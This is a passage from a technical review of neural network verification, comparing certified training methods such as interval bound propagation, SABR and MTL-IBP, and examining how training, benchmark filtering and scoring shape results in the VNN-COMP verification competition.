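Training can also change which verification method works best. In a second experiment, Das and colleagues ran DeepZ and plain interval arithmetic on the same networks. The queries came from Calzone, a tool for proving that altering any three pixels of an image cannot change a network's classification. Calzone saves work by testing larger sets of pixels, since a proof for a large set covers every group of three pixels within it. The table gives the share of queries that each method proved. There were 750,000 queries per network, from 10 images. The last three rows show networks of different designs, all trained with certified patch defence.

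| Training | MNIST, zonotopes | MNIST, intervals | CIFAR-10, zonotopes | CIFAR-10, intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 96.5% | 89.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% |
| PGD | 92.6% | 86.7% | 58.1% | 14.4% |
| CURE | 44.5% | 31.5% | 94.8% | 82.7% |
| Patch defence, medium | 92.4% | 94.6% | 97.6% | 98.9% |
| Patch defence, large | 88.4% | 92.8% | 95.2% | 97.7% |
| Patch defence, convolutional | 84.5% | 84.5% | 85.3% | 96.8% |

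The rows are not comparable because the networks differ in size and Calzone chooses how many pixels to test together by sampling what it can prove on each network. A network on which it can prove more can therefore receive harder queries. This may be why the naturally trained MNIST network has the highest share in the zonotope column.

On the naturally trained CIFAR-10 network, zonotopes proved four times as many queries as intervals. But on the networks trained with certified patch defence, intervals did better in five of six cases and tied in the other.

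Intervals can give tighter bounds than zonotopes, as the toy neuron shows. Its true output is never negative, and interval arithmetic gives it the range [0, 2.5]. The zonotope's slanted band reaches down to −0.9375 when z = −1.5, so its range is [−0.9375, 2.5]. This band adds error but lets the zonotope record which neurons vary together. That record is valuable on an ordinary network, where many effects cancel. Certified patch defence trains on interval bounds, which discourages cancellation, so there the record probably tightens the bounds by less than the extra error loosens them.

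The ranking of bounding methods therefore depends on the networks tested. Testing only networks from certified patch defence would favour intervals, even though intervals prove very little about the natural and PGD-trained networks on CIFAR-10. The reversal was even stronger in the cross-comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, where each of two certificates almost completely failed on the network trained for the other. Both results concern incomplete methods. Exact verifiers can make up for poor bounds by branching, so their ranking may change less.

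The kind of perturbation also matters. Das and colleagues left the SABR and TAPS networks out of the second experiment because zonotopes and intervals could prove far fewer of Calzone's queries on them. SABR and TAPS train for small changes to every pixel, whereas a single Calzone query can allow arbitrary changes to 100 pixels or more. In the first experiment, with at most 30 changed pixels, SABR and TAPS had produced some of the most stable MNIST networks.

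## Certified networks that exact verifiers cannot finish

An exact verifier usually has little left to do on a network trained purely on interval bounds. The certifiably trained networks with the best results today are harder to verify, because their training is designed to leave the bounds loose. In a 2026 test of six such networks, a leading verifier left 2,994 queries undecided after spending 1,000 seconds on each.

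Looser bounds restrict a network less, so it can fit its data better, but they leave more work for the verifier. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) measured both effects by training one seven-layer convolutional architecture with many certified methods and verifying the results with MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier. The table compares pure interval training with MTL-IBP, a newer method explained below, on CIFAR-10. The last column, accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy, is the share of images with neither a counterexample nor a proof.

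| Training | Radius | Accuracy, unperturbed | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval | 2/255 | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% | 0.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% | 3.28% |
| Interval | 8/255 | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% | 0.20% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% | 0.61% |

At the smaller radius, MTL-IBP gained 11 points of accuracy and 8 points of certified accuracy, but the verifier left about 30 times as many images undecided. The MTL-IBP network was still far easier to verify than the adversarially trained one, which reached 72.41% accuracy under attack at 2/255. The verifier could not prove that network robust on any of the first ten images, with 1,000 seconds for each.

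### Penalising relaxation error and branching later

An early method of this kind was IBP-R (IBP regularisation), which De Palma and colleagues published in 2022. They designed it for networks that a branch-and-bound verifier would check after training. It trains against attacks over a region with at least 1.6 times the radius to be verified, so that the network is robust with some margin. It also adds a penalty for each unstable neuron, equal to the area of its triangle relaxation, −l·u/2, where l and u are the bounds on the neuron's input computed by interval arithmetic.

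IBP-R's penalty keeps growing with −l·u, whereas the ReLU stability loss of Xiao and colleagues levels off for very unstable neurons. IBP-R never computes a bound on the final margin, so it is closer to the stability loss than to interval training, although later papers group it with the certified methods.

One version of the method drops the penalty for any training image on which the attack succeeds. A tight relaxation helps only with proofs, and the verifier will probably find a counterexample for such an image.

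De Palma and colleagues verified one network per radius on the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images, excluding those the network misclassified. The verifier had up to 1,800 seconds per image and stopped early if a query seemed likely to time out. They compared three rules for choosing which neuron to split next.

| Radius | Branching rule | Mean time | Mean subproblems | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
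| 2/255 | UPB | 113 s | 931 | 5.70% |
| 2/255 | FSB | 128 s | 1,244 | 6.22% |
| 2/255 | SR | 216 s | 5,185 | 11.66% |
| 8/255 | UPB | 237 s | 936 | 12.55% |
| 8/255 | FSB | 243 s | 795 | 12.92% |
| 8/255 | SR | 304 s | 6,745 | 15.13% |

The subproblem counts leave out every query on which UPB or FSB timed out, so they understate the total work. The averages are still in the hundreds or thousands, whereas more than 95% of the queries on the certifiably trained network in the 2019 mixed-integer study needed no branching. However, the two studies used different verifiers and images, and a few long searches may account for much of an average.

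UPB, which the same paper introduced, scores each unstable neuron by multiplying the height of its triangle at z = 0 by an estimate of how much the triangle's upper edge affects the bound on the margin. The height is 0.9375 for the toy neuron. Splitting the neuron removes the error that this height measures, so a high score suggests that the split will help. SR relies on estimates from a looser relaxation and chooses worse splits. Switching from SR to UPB halved the timeouts on the same network at 2/255.

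### Bounds on a smaller box

*Certified Training* (2022) introduced SABR, which keeps interval bounds in the loss but computes them over only part of the perturbation region. Training first runs an attack, then places a box of radius λε near the point the attack found, moving the box inwards where necessary to keep it within the full region. The method becomes interval training at λ = 1, where the box covers the whole region, and adversarial training at λ = 0, where the box is a single point.

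Suppose an attack on the toy network returns x₁ = x₂ = 0.4 and λ is 0.1. The box then has its centre at 0.41 for both inputs and a radius of 0.01. The neuron that is unstable over the full region stays within [0.3, 0.7] over this box, so it is always active there. The interval bound on the margin is 0.3 over the box, compared with −1.5 over the full region. The instability therefore has little effect on the training loss, but the verifier later has to cover the full region and split the neuron.

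A point outside the small box may have a higher loss than the bound computed for the box, so the SABR loss is not a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. Verification after training is still sound, because the verifier uses only the trained weights and the full region.

### The MTL-IBP loss

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, proposed a simpler way to move between the two extremes. Their MTL-IBP loss is a weighted average:

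(1 − α) · (adversarial loss) + α · (IBP loss).

The IBP loss uses interval bounds over the whole region, and the weight α stays constant during training. Setting α = 0 gives adversarial training, and α = 1 gives pure interval training.

The toy network shows what α controls. With only two labels, the usual classification loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). The smallest margin an attack can find is 0.5, which gives an adversarial loss of 0.47. The interval bound of −1.5 gives an IBP loss of 1.70. Reducing the unstable neuron's weights from ±10 to ±2, as in the earlier example, leaves the smallest true margin at 0.5, so the adversarial loss doesn't change. But it raises the interval bound to 0.1, which lowers the IBP loss to 0.64.

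This change lowers the total loss by 0.53 at α = 0.5, but by only 0.01 at α = 0.01. In the second case, if the larger weights reduce the loss on other images by more than 0.01, training will keep them, and the verifier will have to split the neuron.

A higher α therefore gives tighter bounds and less work for the verifier, but lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on unperturbed images fell steadily as α rose. The share of images that a branch-and-bound verifier could prove robust sometimes rose at first, because many proofs don't finish when α is too low, and then fell as the network classified fewer images correctly.

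The α that gives the best compromise depends strongly on the radius. De Palma and colleagues found that it was between 0.001 and 0.01 for radius 2/255, but around 0.5 for 8/255. Branching is less effective for large perturbations, so training must tighten the bounds more. De Palma and colleagues also expect the best α to be higher when the verifier is less precise.

The CTBench networks fit this account. Among the certified training methods tested at small radii, those with looser bounds consistently had higher certified accuracy. The best had a tightness close to 0, on a scale where 1 means the intervals are exact. At large radii, the bounds were much tighter, and certified accuracy was less clearly related to tightness.

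The form of the mixture seems to matter less than its strength. De Palma and colleagues also tried averaging the margins before computing the loss, and averaging the logarithms of the two losses. With careful tuning, these variants and SABR gave fairly similar results. The losses that most closely approximated the worst case did not produce the best networks. At 2/255 the best trade-off came from a loss that was above the worst case on average, and at 8/255 from one that was below it.

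### Sixty thousand queries

Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University built a benchmark, Challenging Certified Training, from networks of this kind for the 2026 verification competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it contains six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, a standard and a wider one for each of three combinations of images and radius. Before choosing the competition queries, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table's last column adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy to give an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

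| Images and radius | Network | Accuracy, unperturbed | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
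| | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

The 2,994 timeouts are 4.99% of the 60,000 queries, so the verifier finished about 95%. That figure somewhat overstates the verifier's performance, because about 39% of the queries concern images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation, and those need no search. The verifier timed out on about 8% of the queries on correctly classified images. The timed-out queries would take almost 35 days if run one after another.

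Verification of the wide CIFAR-10 network timed out on 14.33% of queries at radius 2/255, but on only 1.32% for its counterpart at 8/255. A larger region should be harder to verify, and the IBP-R networks did have more than twice as many timeouts at 8/255 as at 2/255. Stronger IBP training at 8/255 probably explains the reversal. If Kaulen's tuning produced values of α like those that De Palma and colleagues found best, the IBP loss had at least 50 times as much weight at 8/255 as at 2/255. The larger radius also contributes, because the interval bounds influence the first layer's weights in proportion to the radius. The benchmark's description does not list the values of α, so this explanation is an inference.

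Lower accuracy also contributes to the contrast. The network trained for 8/255 misclassifies 42% of the unperturbed images, which leaves fewer that could time out. Among the images that the verifier either proved robust or left undecided, timeouts account for 19% at 2/255 and 4% at 8/255, which narrows the gap from a factor of eleven to five.

Similarly, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts at 2/255 but made no difference at 8/255. Many of the extra neurons may stay unstable when the pressure from the interval bounds is weak and become stable when it is stronger. Counting the unstable neurons in these networks would test this explanation.

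### The sixty competition queries

The competition used only 60 of these queries. Kaulen sorted each network's queries by how long α,β-CROWN had taken, and drew ten at random from four groups:

- two that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that timed out

Queries that had previously timed out therefore make up 30% of the competition set, six times their share of the original queries. The competition also capped total running time, which allowed an average of at most six minutes per query.

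| Tool | Proved | Counterexamples | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 38 of the 60. These were chosen to be hard, so its 63% success rate is compatible with the 95% it achieved on the full set.

SuperSimple, which never branches, proved nothing here, although it nearly matched the best tools on the CORA benchmark. The proofs on the MTL-IBP networks evidently needed branching, or at least tighter bounds than SuperSimple computes.

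The published results number the queries, and the solve times suggest that each network's ten queries are ordered from the fastest group to the former timeouts. If so, the tools settled three of the 18 former timeouts, all by finding counterexamples. Vibecheck found each of the three in under ten seconds, and SuperSimple found two of them. The original runs had apparently spent 1,000 seconds on each of these queries without finding a counterexample. None of the tools proved a former timeout robust, and 15 remain undecided.

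On the same reading, there were six queries that no tool solved, although α,β-CROWN had originally finished them in 100 to 1,000 seconds, probably because the competition allowed less time or used slower hardware. The ranking of tools also changes from query to query. NeuralSAT took 14 seconds to prove a property that took α,β-CROWN 69 seconds and Vibecheck 246, although NeuralSAT solved far fewer queries overall.

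### When a timeout looks like fragility

A timeout lowers certified accuracy as much as a counterexample does. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly six points lower than the standard network's. But the wide network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 60.28% to 74.61%, and the standard network's anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. The ranges overlap, so the wide network may be more robust. In the IBP-R experiment, a better branching rule alone settled about 6% more of the queries at 2/255, with no change to the network.

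Verification time also affects which networks researchers consider. On a reduced version of ImageNet, De Palma and colleagues ran branch and bound only on networks with an α of at least 0.05, because verifying the others would have taken too long. They suspect that lower values of α would have given better results.

Tuning raises the same problem because it requires training and checking many networks. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore used a fast incomplete verifier to guide their search over training settings and used complete verification only for the final assessment. This makes a broad search feasible, but it could miss networks that only a branch-and-bound verifier can prove robust.

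### Comparisons with poorly tuned baselines

Published gains from newer training methods can also come from unequal testing and tuning. Mao and colleagues point out that papers often quote older results obtained with a different verifier or time budget, and that authors tune the baselines too little. CTBench retrains every method, searching systematically over settings, and evaluates them all with the same verifier. It also corrects errors in how earlier code handled batch normalisation.

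On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer result in the literature beat pure interval training by 0.52 points of certified accuracy. In CTBench, the lead shrank to 0.15 points. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, MTL-IBP's lead over interval training fell only from 10.4 to 8.4 points. Poor tuning therefore explains at most part of the benefit of looser bounds at small radii.

Tuning for a single number is also a problem, because accuracy and certified accuracy trade off against each other. CTBench's MTL-IBP network has 1.2 points more certified accuracy at 2/255 than the original paper's but 1.3 points less accuracy on unperturbed images, so neither is better on both measures. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos instead compare Pareto fronts, sets of networks in which neither measure can improve without the other getting worse. They searched automatically over learning rates, training radii, attack settings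 and the weight on the interval loss, with three random starts for each method.

Most methods did better than their original papers reported, and according to the study's summary, earlier evaluations underestimated the older ones most. Recent progress was smaller than the literature suggests, especially at larger radii. No method was best in every case. SABR generally did better where accuracy on unperturbed images was high, and MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees.

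### Variation between training runs

Chance can matter as well as tuning. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small residual networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. They trained each network until it reached 99.4% test accuracy, then ran α,β-CROWN on 100 test images per network, with a limit of five minutes per image.

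The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified accuracies at a perturbation radius of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. When Le and Cao split the images into two halves, the networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.966, so the choice of images explains little of the spread. On a second task, detecting frost in pictures of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points, but the correlation between halves fell as low as 0.31.

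Only completed proofs count in these figures. Some seeds may have produced networks that are just as robust but take longer than five minutes to verify, so the spread could partly reflect solve time.

Le and Cao surveyed 11 papers on certified robustness, none of which gave confidence intervals. The largest improvement was 9.85 points, and they conclude that such improvements are unconvincing. But their own networks were ordinarily trained, while most of the surveyed papers concern methods meant to make networks certifiable, and such networks seem to vary much less. Over three runs of IBP-R on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.18 points at 2/255 and 0.01 at 8/255. The large spread among ordinarily trained networks is a more direct problem for studies that compare certified training with a single such network, since another seed could have made that network much easier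 or harder to verify.

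## Which networks enter the verification competition

The teams that build verifiers also choose many of the networks used to test them. These teams have competed every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Researchers also reuse its benchmarks, as Li and Nguyen did for ReluSplitter. The way a network is trained can change its verification time by a factor of tens, so the choice of networks affects how capable the verifiers appear.

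### Votes, time limits and points

A benchmark is a set of related queries, often on one network or a few similar ones. Competing teams and outside groups, including companies, propose benchmarks each spring, and the teams vote on them. Under the 2026 rules described by Ladner and colleagues, a benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and otherwise it enters an extended track with its own ranking. In 2026, 24 benchmarks entered the regular track and six entered the extended track.

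The time limits for all of a benchmark's queries may total at most six hours. In the 2019 mixed-integer study, verifying the adversarially trained convolutional network took an average of 136 seconds per image, with a 20-minute limit. A benchmark built from that network could include only 18 images with the same limit. With 200 images, the limit would fall to 108 seconds per image, which is less than the average time in the study.

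Tools earn no points for queries they leave undecided. Within each benchmark, the competition scales each tool's points relative to the best tool's, so every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, whatever its size or difficulty.

These rules probably favour networks that at least some verifiers can settle within a few minutes. This is an inference, as the organisers don't describe such an effect, and the scoring partly works against it. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points however few queries it solves, so a hard benchmark can be worth as much as an easy one. On Challenging Certified Training, α,β-CROWN solved only 38 of 60 queries and still got full marks. A benchmark doesn't affect the ranking if every tool solves it, or if none can and nobody gets points. LinearizeNN, which concerns a controller for taxiing aircraft, came close to being solved by every tool in the 2026 competition,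 where nine tools solved all 60 of its queries.

The vote kept out very few benchmarks in 2026, although it could add to the pressure because a team has little reason to support a benchmark that its own tool can't handle. The regular track included a traffic-sign benchmark on which only three tools scored any points. The organisers didn't enforce the time cap strictly either. The limits for LinearizeNN add up to 15 hours, and those for ml4acopf, a benchmark about power grids, add up to 11.5.

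The organisers openly prefer problems of medium difficulty. Brix, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)*, advise proposers to avoid tasks that no tool can solve and tasks that every tool can solve completely. They explain that the competition is meant to show where verification can succeed and how the tools differ. Their advice doesn't mention training.

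Proposers mostly report simplifying a network's design. The team that proposed the vision transformers (image classifiers built on the attention mechanism of language models) reduced the number of layers and attention heads because transformers are hard to verify. For YOLO, an object detector, the proposers replaced most of the network with a much smaller one. None of them says that the competition's rules led them to use certified training. The CORA team comes closest because it deliberately included training methods meant to make verification easier.

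The developers of α,β-CROWN, the winning tool, proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, some with collaborators. They know these networks well, which may help their tool. Any advantage can't be large, though, because Vibecheck, a tool from another university, solved at least 89% as many queries as α,β-CROWN on each of the seven.

### Training, input size and radius

Brix and colleagues report that in the competition's first three years, most benchmarks used networks trained without regard to later certification, because certified training still reduced accuracy too much. This suggests that the competition did not simply select networks that are easy to verify, since most would then probably have had certified training.

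The 2026 descriptions are similar. Six of the 24 regular benchmarks appear to include networks trained at least partly on computed bounds: Challenging Certified Training, CORA, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, the vision transformers, and LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a controller. Two more, YOLO and safeNLP, use only adversarial training. Another two contain networks whose weights were constructed directly rather than trained. Most of the other 14 descriptions don't mention robust training, and several don't mention training at all.

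The table shows how training relates to the size of the problem. The last three columns give α,β-CROWN's results as shares of all queries.

| Benchmark | Training | Input values | Allowed change | Proved | Counterexample | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CROWN bound | 3,072 | unknown | 63.5% | 16.5% | 80.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Probably CROWN bound | 9,408 | unknown | 69.5% | 19.0% | 88.5% |
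| Challenging Certified Training | MTL-IBP | 3,072 or more | 1/255 to 8/255 | 45.0% | 18.3% | 63.3% |
| CORA | Natural, interval, set-based | 784 or 3,072 | unknown | 13.9% | 70.6% | 84.4% |
| Vision transformers | PGD, one with a small IBP term | 3,072 | 1/255 | 61.5% | 0% | 61.5% |
| YOLO | Adversarial with L1 penalty | 8,112 | unknown | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| safeNLP | PGD | 30 | box around rephrased sentences | 38.7% | 61.3% | 100% |
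| ACAS Xu | Unknown, probably natural | 5 | wide ranges of flight data | 74.7% | 25.3% | 100% |
| MetaRoom | Unknown | 5,376 | very small camera movements | 93.0% | 6.0% | 99.0% |
| Collins RUL | No robust training mentioned | 400 to 800 | often only 2 to 16 inputs | 72.6% | 27.4% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | No robust training mentioned | 2,700 to 12,288 | 1 to 15, probably brightness steps | 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

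CROWN, which gives α,β-CROWN part of its name, is a method of passing linear bounds through a network. The proposers of the 2022 benchmark say they trained its CIFAR-100 networks with CROWN. The TinyImageNet network comes from the same benchmark, so it probably had the same training. The ACAS Xu networks appeared in the 2017 paper on Reluplex, before the certified training methods described above, so they probably had natural training.

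In benchmarks where thousands of inputs can change at once and most queries end in proofs, the networks usually had some form of robust training. Benchmarks without such training tend to be manageable for other reasons. ACAS Xu has only five inputs and 300 neurons. Its original queries took from seconds to days, and some never finished, but three tools now solve all 186 with a limit of under two minutes per query. The Collins RUL networks, which estimate how long an aircraft component will last, have hundreds of inputs, but their robustness queries let at most 16 vary.

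MetaRoom shows that a small radius can make queries much easier to prove. Its networks recognise objects in a room, and each query tests whether the network's answer stays the same when the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or rotates by 0.00025 degrees. The proposers turned each movement into a lower and an upper limit for every pixel, so all 5,376 inputs can vary, but only slightly. The tool n2v, which proved nothing on CIFAR-100, proved 91 of the 100 MetaRoom queries.

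The traffic-sign networks have none of these advantages, and no tool proved any of their 45 properties. They are unusual, though, because their weights and most of their internal signals are restricted to +1 and −1, which many verifiers support poorly. The 36 counterexamples also show that most of the properties were false, so the lack of proofs is weak evidence of how hard the networks are to verify.

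Results vary widely among the adversarially trained networks. safeNLP has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs, so the search stays fairly small even if every neuron is unstable, and two tools solved all 1,080 queries. Each query covers a box around the numerical representations of one sentence and its rephrasings. The PGD attack used in training searched the same kind of box, yet 61% of the queries have counterexamples. On the vision transformers, α,β-CROWN left 77 of 200 queries undecided at a radius of only 1/255. These benchmarks differ in so many ways that the table can't isolate the effect of training.

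### Filters that remove the easy queries

For CIFAR-100, the proposers ran plain CROWN on test images and discarded every image it could prove robust. They kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the benchmark, to catch tools that wrongly report images as robust. They prepared TinyImageNet in a similar way.

For the vision transformers, the filter removed images that a CROWN-like method could easily verify and those on which a PGD attack with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts succeeded. Most of the remaining queries had neither a quick proof nor a quick counterexample.

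To see how such a filter changes a percentage, suppose an attack succeeds on 300 of 1,000 images for each of two networks. CROWN proves another 600 images robust on the first network, which leaves 100 after filtering, but only 100 on the second, which leaves 600. If an exact verifier then solves 60 of the 100 and 360 of the 600, it scores 60% on both benchmarks. Over all 1,000 images, the attack, CROWN and the exact verifier together settle 96% of the queries on the first network and 76% on the second.

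The filter can therefore hide the benefit of certified training. Training on the CROWN bound increases the number of images that CROWN can prove, and the CIFAR-100 filter removes those images. α,β-CROWN solved 80% of the remaining images, which CROWN could not prove even after this training. The tool might solve a much larger share of all test images. The 80% also can't be compared with the 84.4% on CORA, whose description mentions no such filter.

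The percentage can also depend on which method was used to filter the queries, so it doesn't measure how well a verification method works in general. SuperSimple, the tool that never branches, proved nothing on either of the two filtered ResNet benchmarks, although it did well on the CORA benchmark. The filter had already removed every query that CROWN could prove, and CROWN is the first bounding method SuperSimple tries. SuperSimple also tries an optimised version of CROWN, which might have proved some of the remaining queries, but it ran without a graphics processor and may have run out of time. A filter based on another method, such as zonotopes, would have left a different set of queries and might have favoured different tools.

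Proposers can also filter by changing the property. The ml4acopf team adjusted the perturbation size and the permitted error until a simple PGD attack no longer found violations. Some properties were still false, since the best tools found six counterexamples among the 69 queries.

Removing attackable images also makes wrong answers harder to detect. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT solved 24.5% of the CIFAR-100 queries, and the organisers rejected ten of its results on other benchmarks as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. Its transformer proofs may be correct, but a program that answered "proved" to every query would have received the same score. Under the scoring rule, ACT's result reduced α,β-CROWN's score on the transformer benchmark to 61.5.

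Brix and colleagues had warned of this problem and suggested that every benchmark include some false properties. Another response is SoundnessBench, for which the α,β-CROWN team hid counterexamples from standard attacks. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found 45 of these counterexamples and PyRAT, which came third overall, found seven.

### How the competition has changed since 2020

The first edition of the competition had eight teams, five benchmarks and no official winner. According to Brix and colleagues, each team used its own hardware, with 4 to 40 processors, so solve times were not comparable. The largest network had 855,600 parameters. By 2022 the competition had 12 scored benchmarks, and the largest network, VGG-16, had 138 million parameters.

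The six-hour cap dates from 2021. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021) reports that the organisers began that year to run every tool themselves, on cloud machines of equal cost. Each team could then propose one benchmark. From 2022 a team could submit or endorse two, which let companies contribute networks without entering a tool. The competition began splitting benchmarks into two tracks by vote in 2024. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. The regular track grew by half in 2026.

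A scoring change in 2022 gave tools much more credit for attacking networks that are easy to fool, which are often naturally trained. In 2021, a counterexample that a simple attack could find earned one point, while a proof or a harder counterexample earned ten. Since 2022, every correct answer has earned ten points. On safeNLP, SuperSimple found all 662 counterexamples but only 161 of the 418 proofs, and it scored 76.2. Under the 2021 rule, it would have scored 47 if the simple attack had found the same counterexamples.

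The organisers have also tried to stop teams from fitting their tools to particular queries. Since 2022, proposers have had to supply a way of generating fresh random queries, and teams choose their settings before the final test set is public (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). But the networks are known in advance, and teams could tune their tools for each benchmark, and in practice for each network. The results therefore show how a verifier performs after its developers have tuned it for those weights.

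Progress is also hard to measure from year to year because the benchmarks change. The organisers kept one set of CIFAR-10 queries from 2020 as an unscored extra in 2021 and 2022, but by then the tools had solved nearly all of them. Since Challenging Certified Training was introduced, certified training no longer means that a benchmark is easy.

### The networks in published evaluations

Research papers draw on a wider range of networks than the competition does. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, collected 79 image classifiers from public repositories of verification research. Their list gives the training method of each:

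| Images | Natural | PGD | Certified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 24 | 13 | 4 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 14 | 13 | 11 | 38 |

Nearly half of the networks were naturally trained, so published evaluations have not relied only on networks designed for verification. But certified training is much more common on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. Among the few networks that the researchers took from the competition, the three for MNIST were naturally trained, while the two for CIFAR-10, which also appear in simplified versions, had certified training. Proposers may have needed certified training to make larger images manageable, though the list doesn't give their reasons.

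König and colleagues tested eight exact verifiers with their default settings, as an ordinary user might run them. They used 100 images per network and a main radius of 0.012, about 3/255. To compare tools at equal cost, they gave those that ran on CPUs an hour per query and those that needed GPUs about 77 seconds. The table shows results for five of the verifiers on the ReLU networks without pooling layers, with 2,500 queries per image dataset.

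| Verifier | MNIST, solved | MNIST, proofs | CIFAR-10, solved | CIFAR-10, proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | 2,245 | 2,143 | 1,819 | 61 |
| MN-BaB | 2,083 | 2,025 | 1,622 | 16 |
| BaDNB | 1,171 | 1,072 | 2,217 | 86 |
| VeriNet | 1,799 | 1,675 | 841 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,754 | 1,686 | 76 | 26 |

At the same radius, almost all the solved MNIST queries ended in proofs, while almost all the solved CIFAR-10 queries ended in counterexamples. The number of solved queries therefore mainly reflects how well a verifier finds proofs on MNIST and counterexamples on CIFAR-10. nnenum solved the fewest CIFAR-10 queries of the eight verifiers but produced the third-highest number of proofs. There were surprisingly few CIFAR-10 proofs given that 11 of the networks were certifiably trained, although at least eight of those had training radii of only 1/255 or 2/255.

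How the tools compare also depends on the perturbation radius, which König and colleagues varied from 0.004 to 0.04 on MNIST. Marabou solved far fewer queries than most other CPU-based tools at the small radii but matched or beat them at the large ones. No tool was best everywhere, and combining tools sometimes helped. On CIFAR-10, running VeriNet and Neurify for half an hour each solved 963 queries, compared with 915 for Neurify alone in an hour. On MNIST, a similar pairing of VeriNet and nnenum solved only 18 more queries than VeriNet alone.

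Some of this variation comes from tool failures rather than from how hard the networks are to verify. BaDNB's low MNIST total came from unsupported network structures and other technical failures, and nnenum often exceeded the 3 GB memory limit. These failures matter to users, but they are not evidence about relaxations or unstable neurons.

In the 2022 competition, König and colleagues found much less variation among the tools that used graphics processors. The α,β-CROWN team's entry was the strongest of these tools in every category. König and colleagues attribute the difference in variation mainly to the number and variety of networks, since the competition used only 17 networks for this kind of query. Tuning probably contributed too, because competitors had prepared their tools for those networks, while the larger study used default settings. The study doesn't break down its results by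 training method, so it's unclear how many of the unsolved queries came from its 38 naturally trained networks.

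## Verifying networks that were not trained for it

Verifiers have become far faster since 2017, but much of the evidence for this comes from networks whose training, size or input region made proofs easier. A set of seven image classifiers provides a better test, because nobody trained them with a verifier in mind and researchers have re-verified the same weights with each new method since 2020.

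*Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) calls a network verification-agnostic if its training takes no account of how it will later be verified. The paper gives three reasons for wanting to verify such networks. First, training methods that produce robust networks do not always produce verifiable ones. Second, large companies often can't easily change their training pipelines. Third, the property to be verified sometimes contains a network, such as a generative model that describes how lighting can change in a photograph, and that network needs verifying too, even if the classifier had certified training.

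All seven "agnostic" networks were trained adversarially, so they are not ordinary networks. Some were trained on the adversarial loss alone and others ("mixed" below) on the average of the adversarial and natural losses. For CIFAR-10, the training radius was either 2.2/255, just above the radius to be verified, or twice that.

### A semidefinite bound that fits in memory

Dathathri and colleagues compared a linear-program relaxation with a new way of solving the semidefinite relaxation of Raghunathan and colleagues. The table shows some of their results on 500 test images. Only the two CIFAR-10 networks belong to the set of seven. The adversarially trained MNIST network has the same layers as the one in the set, but its training radius was 0.1 instead of 0.3.

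| Images and radius | Training | Accuracy under attack | Proved, linear program | Proved, semidefinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | Linear-program bound | 81.2% | 79.4% | 80.2% |
| MNIST, 0.1 | Adversarial | 95.2% | 0.4% | 87.8% |
| MNIST, 0.05 | Natural | 46.6% | 1.8% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Mixed | 53.0% | 5.8% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Adversarial, larger network | 64.0% | 2.2% | 32.8% |

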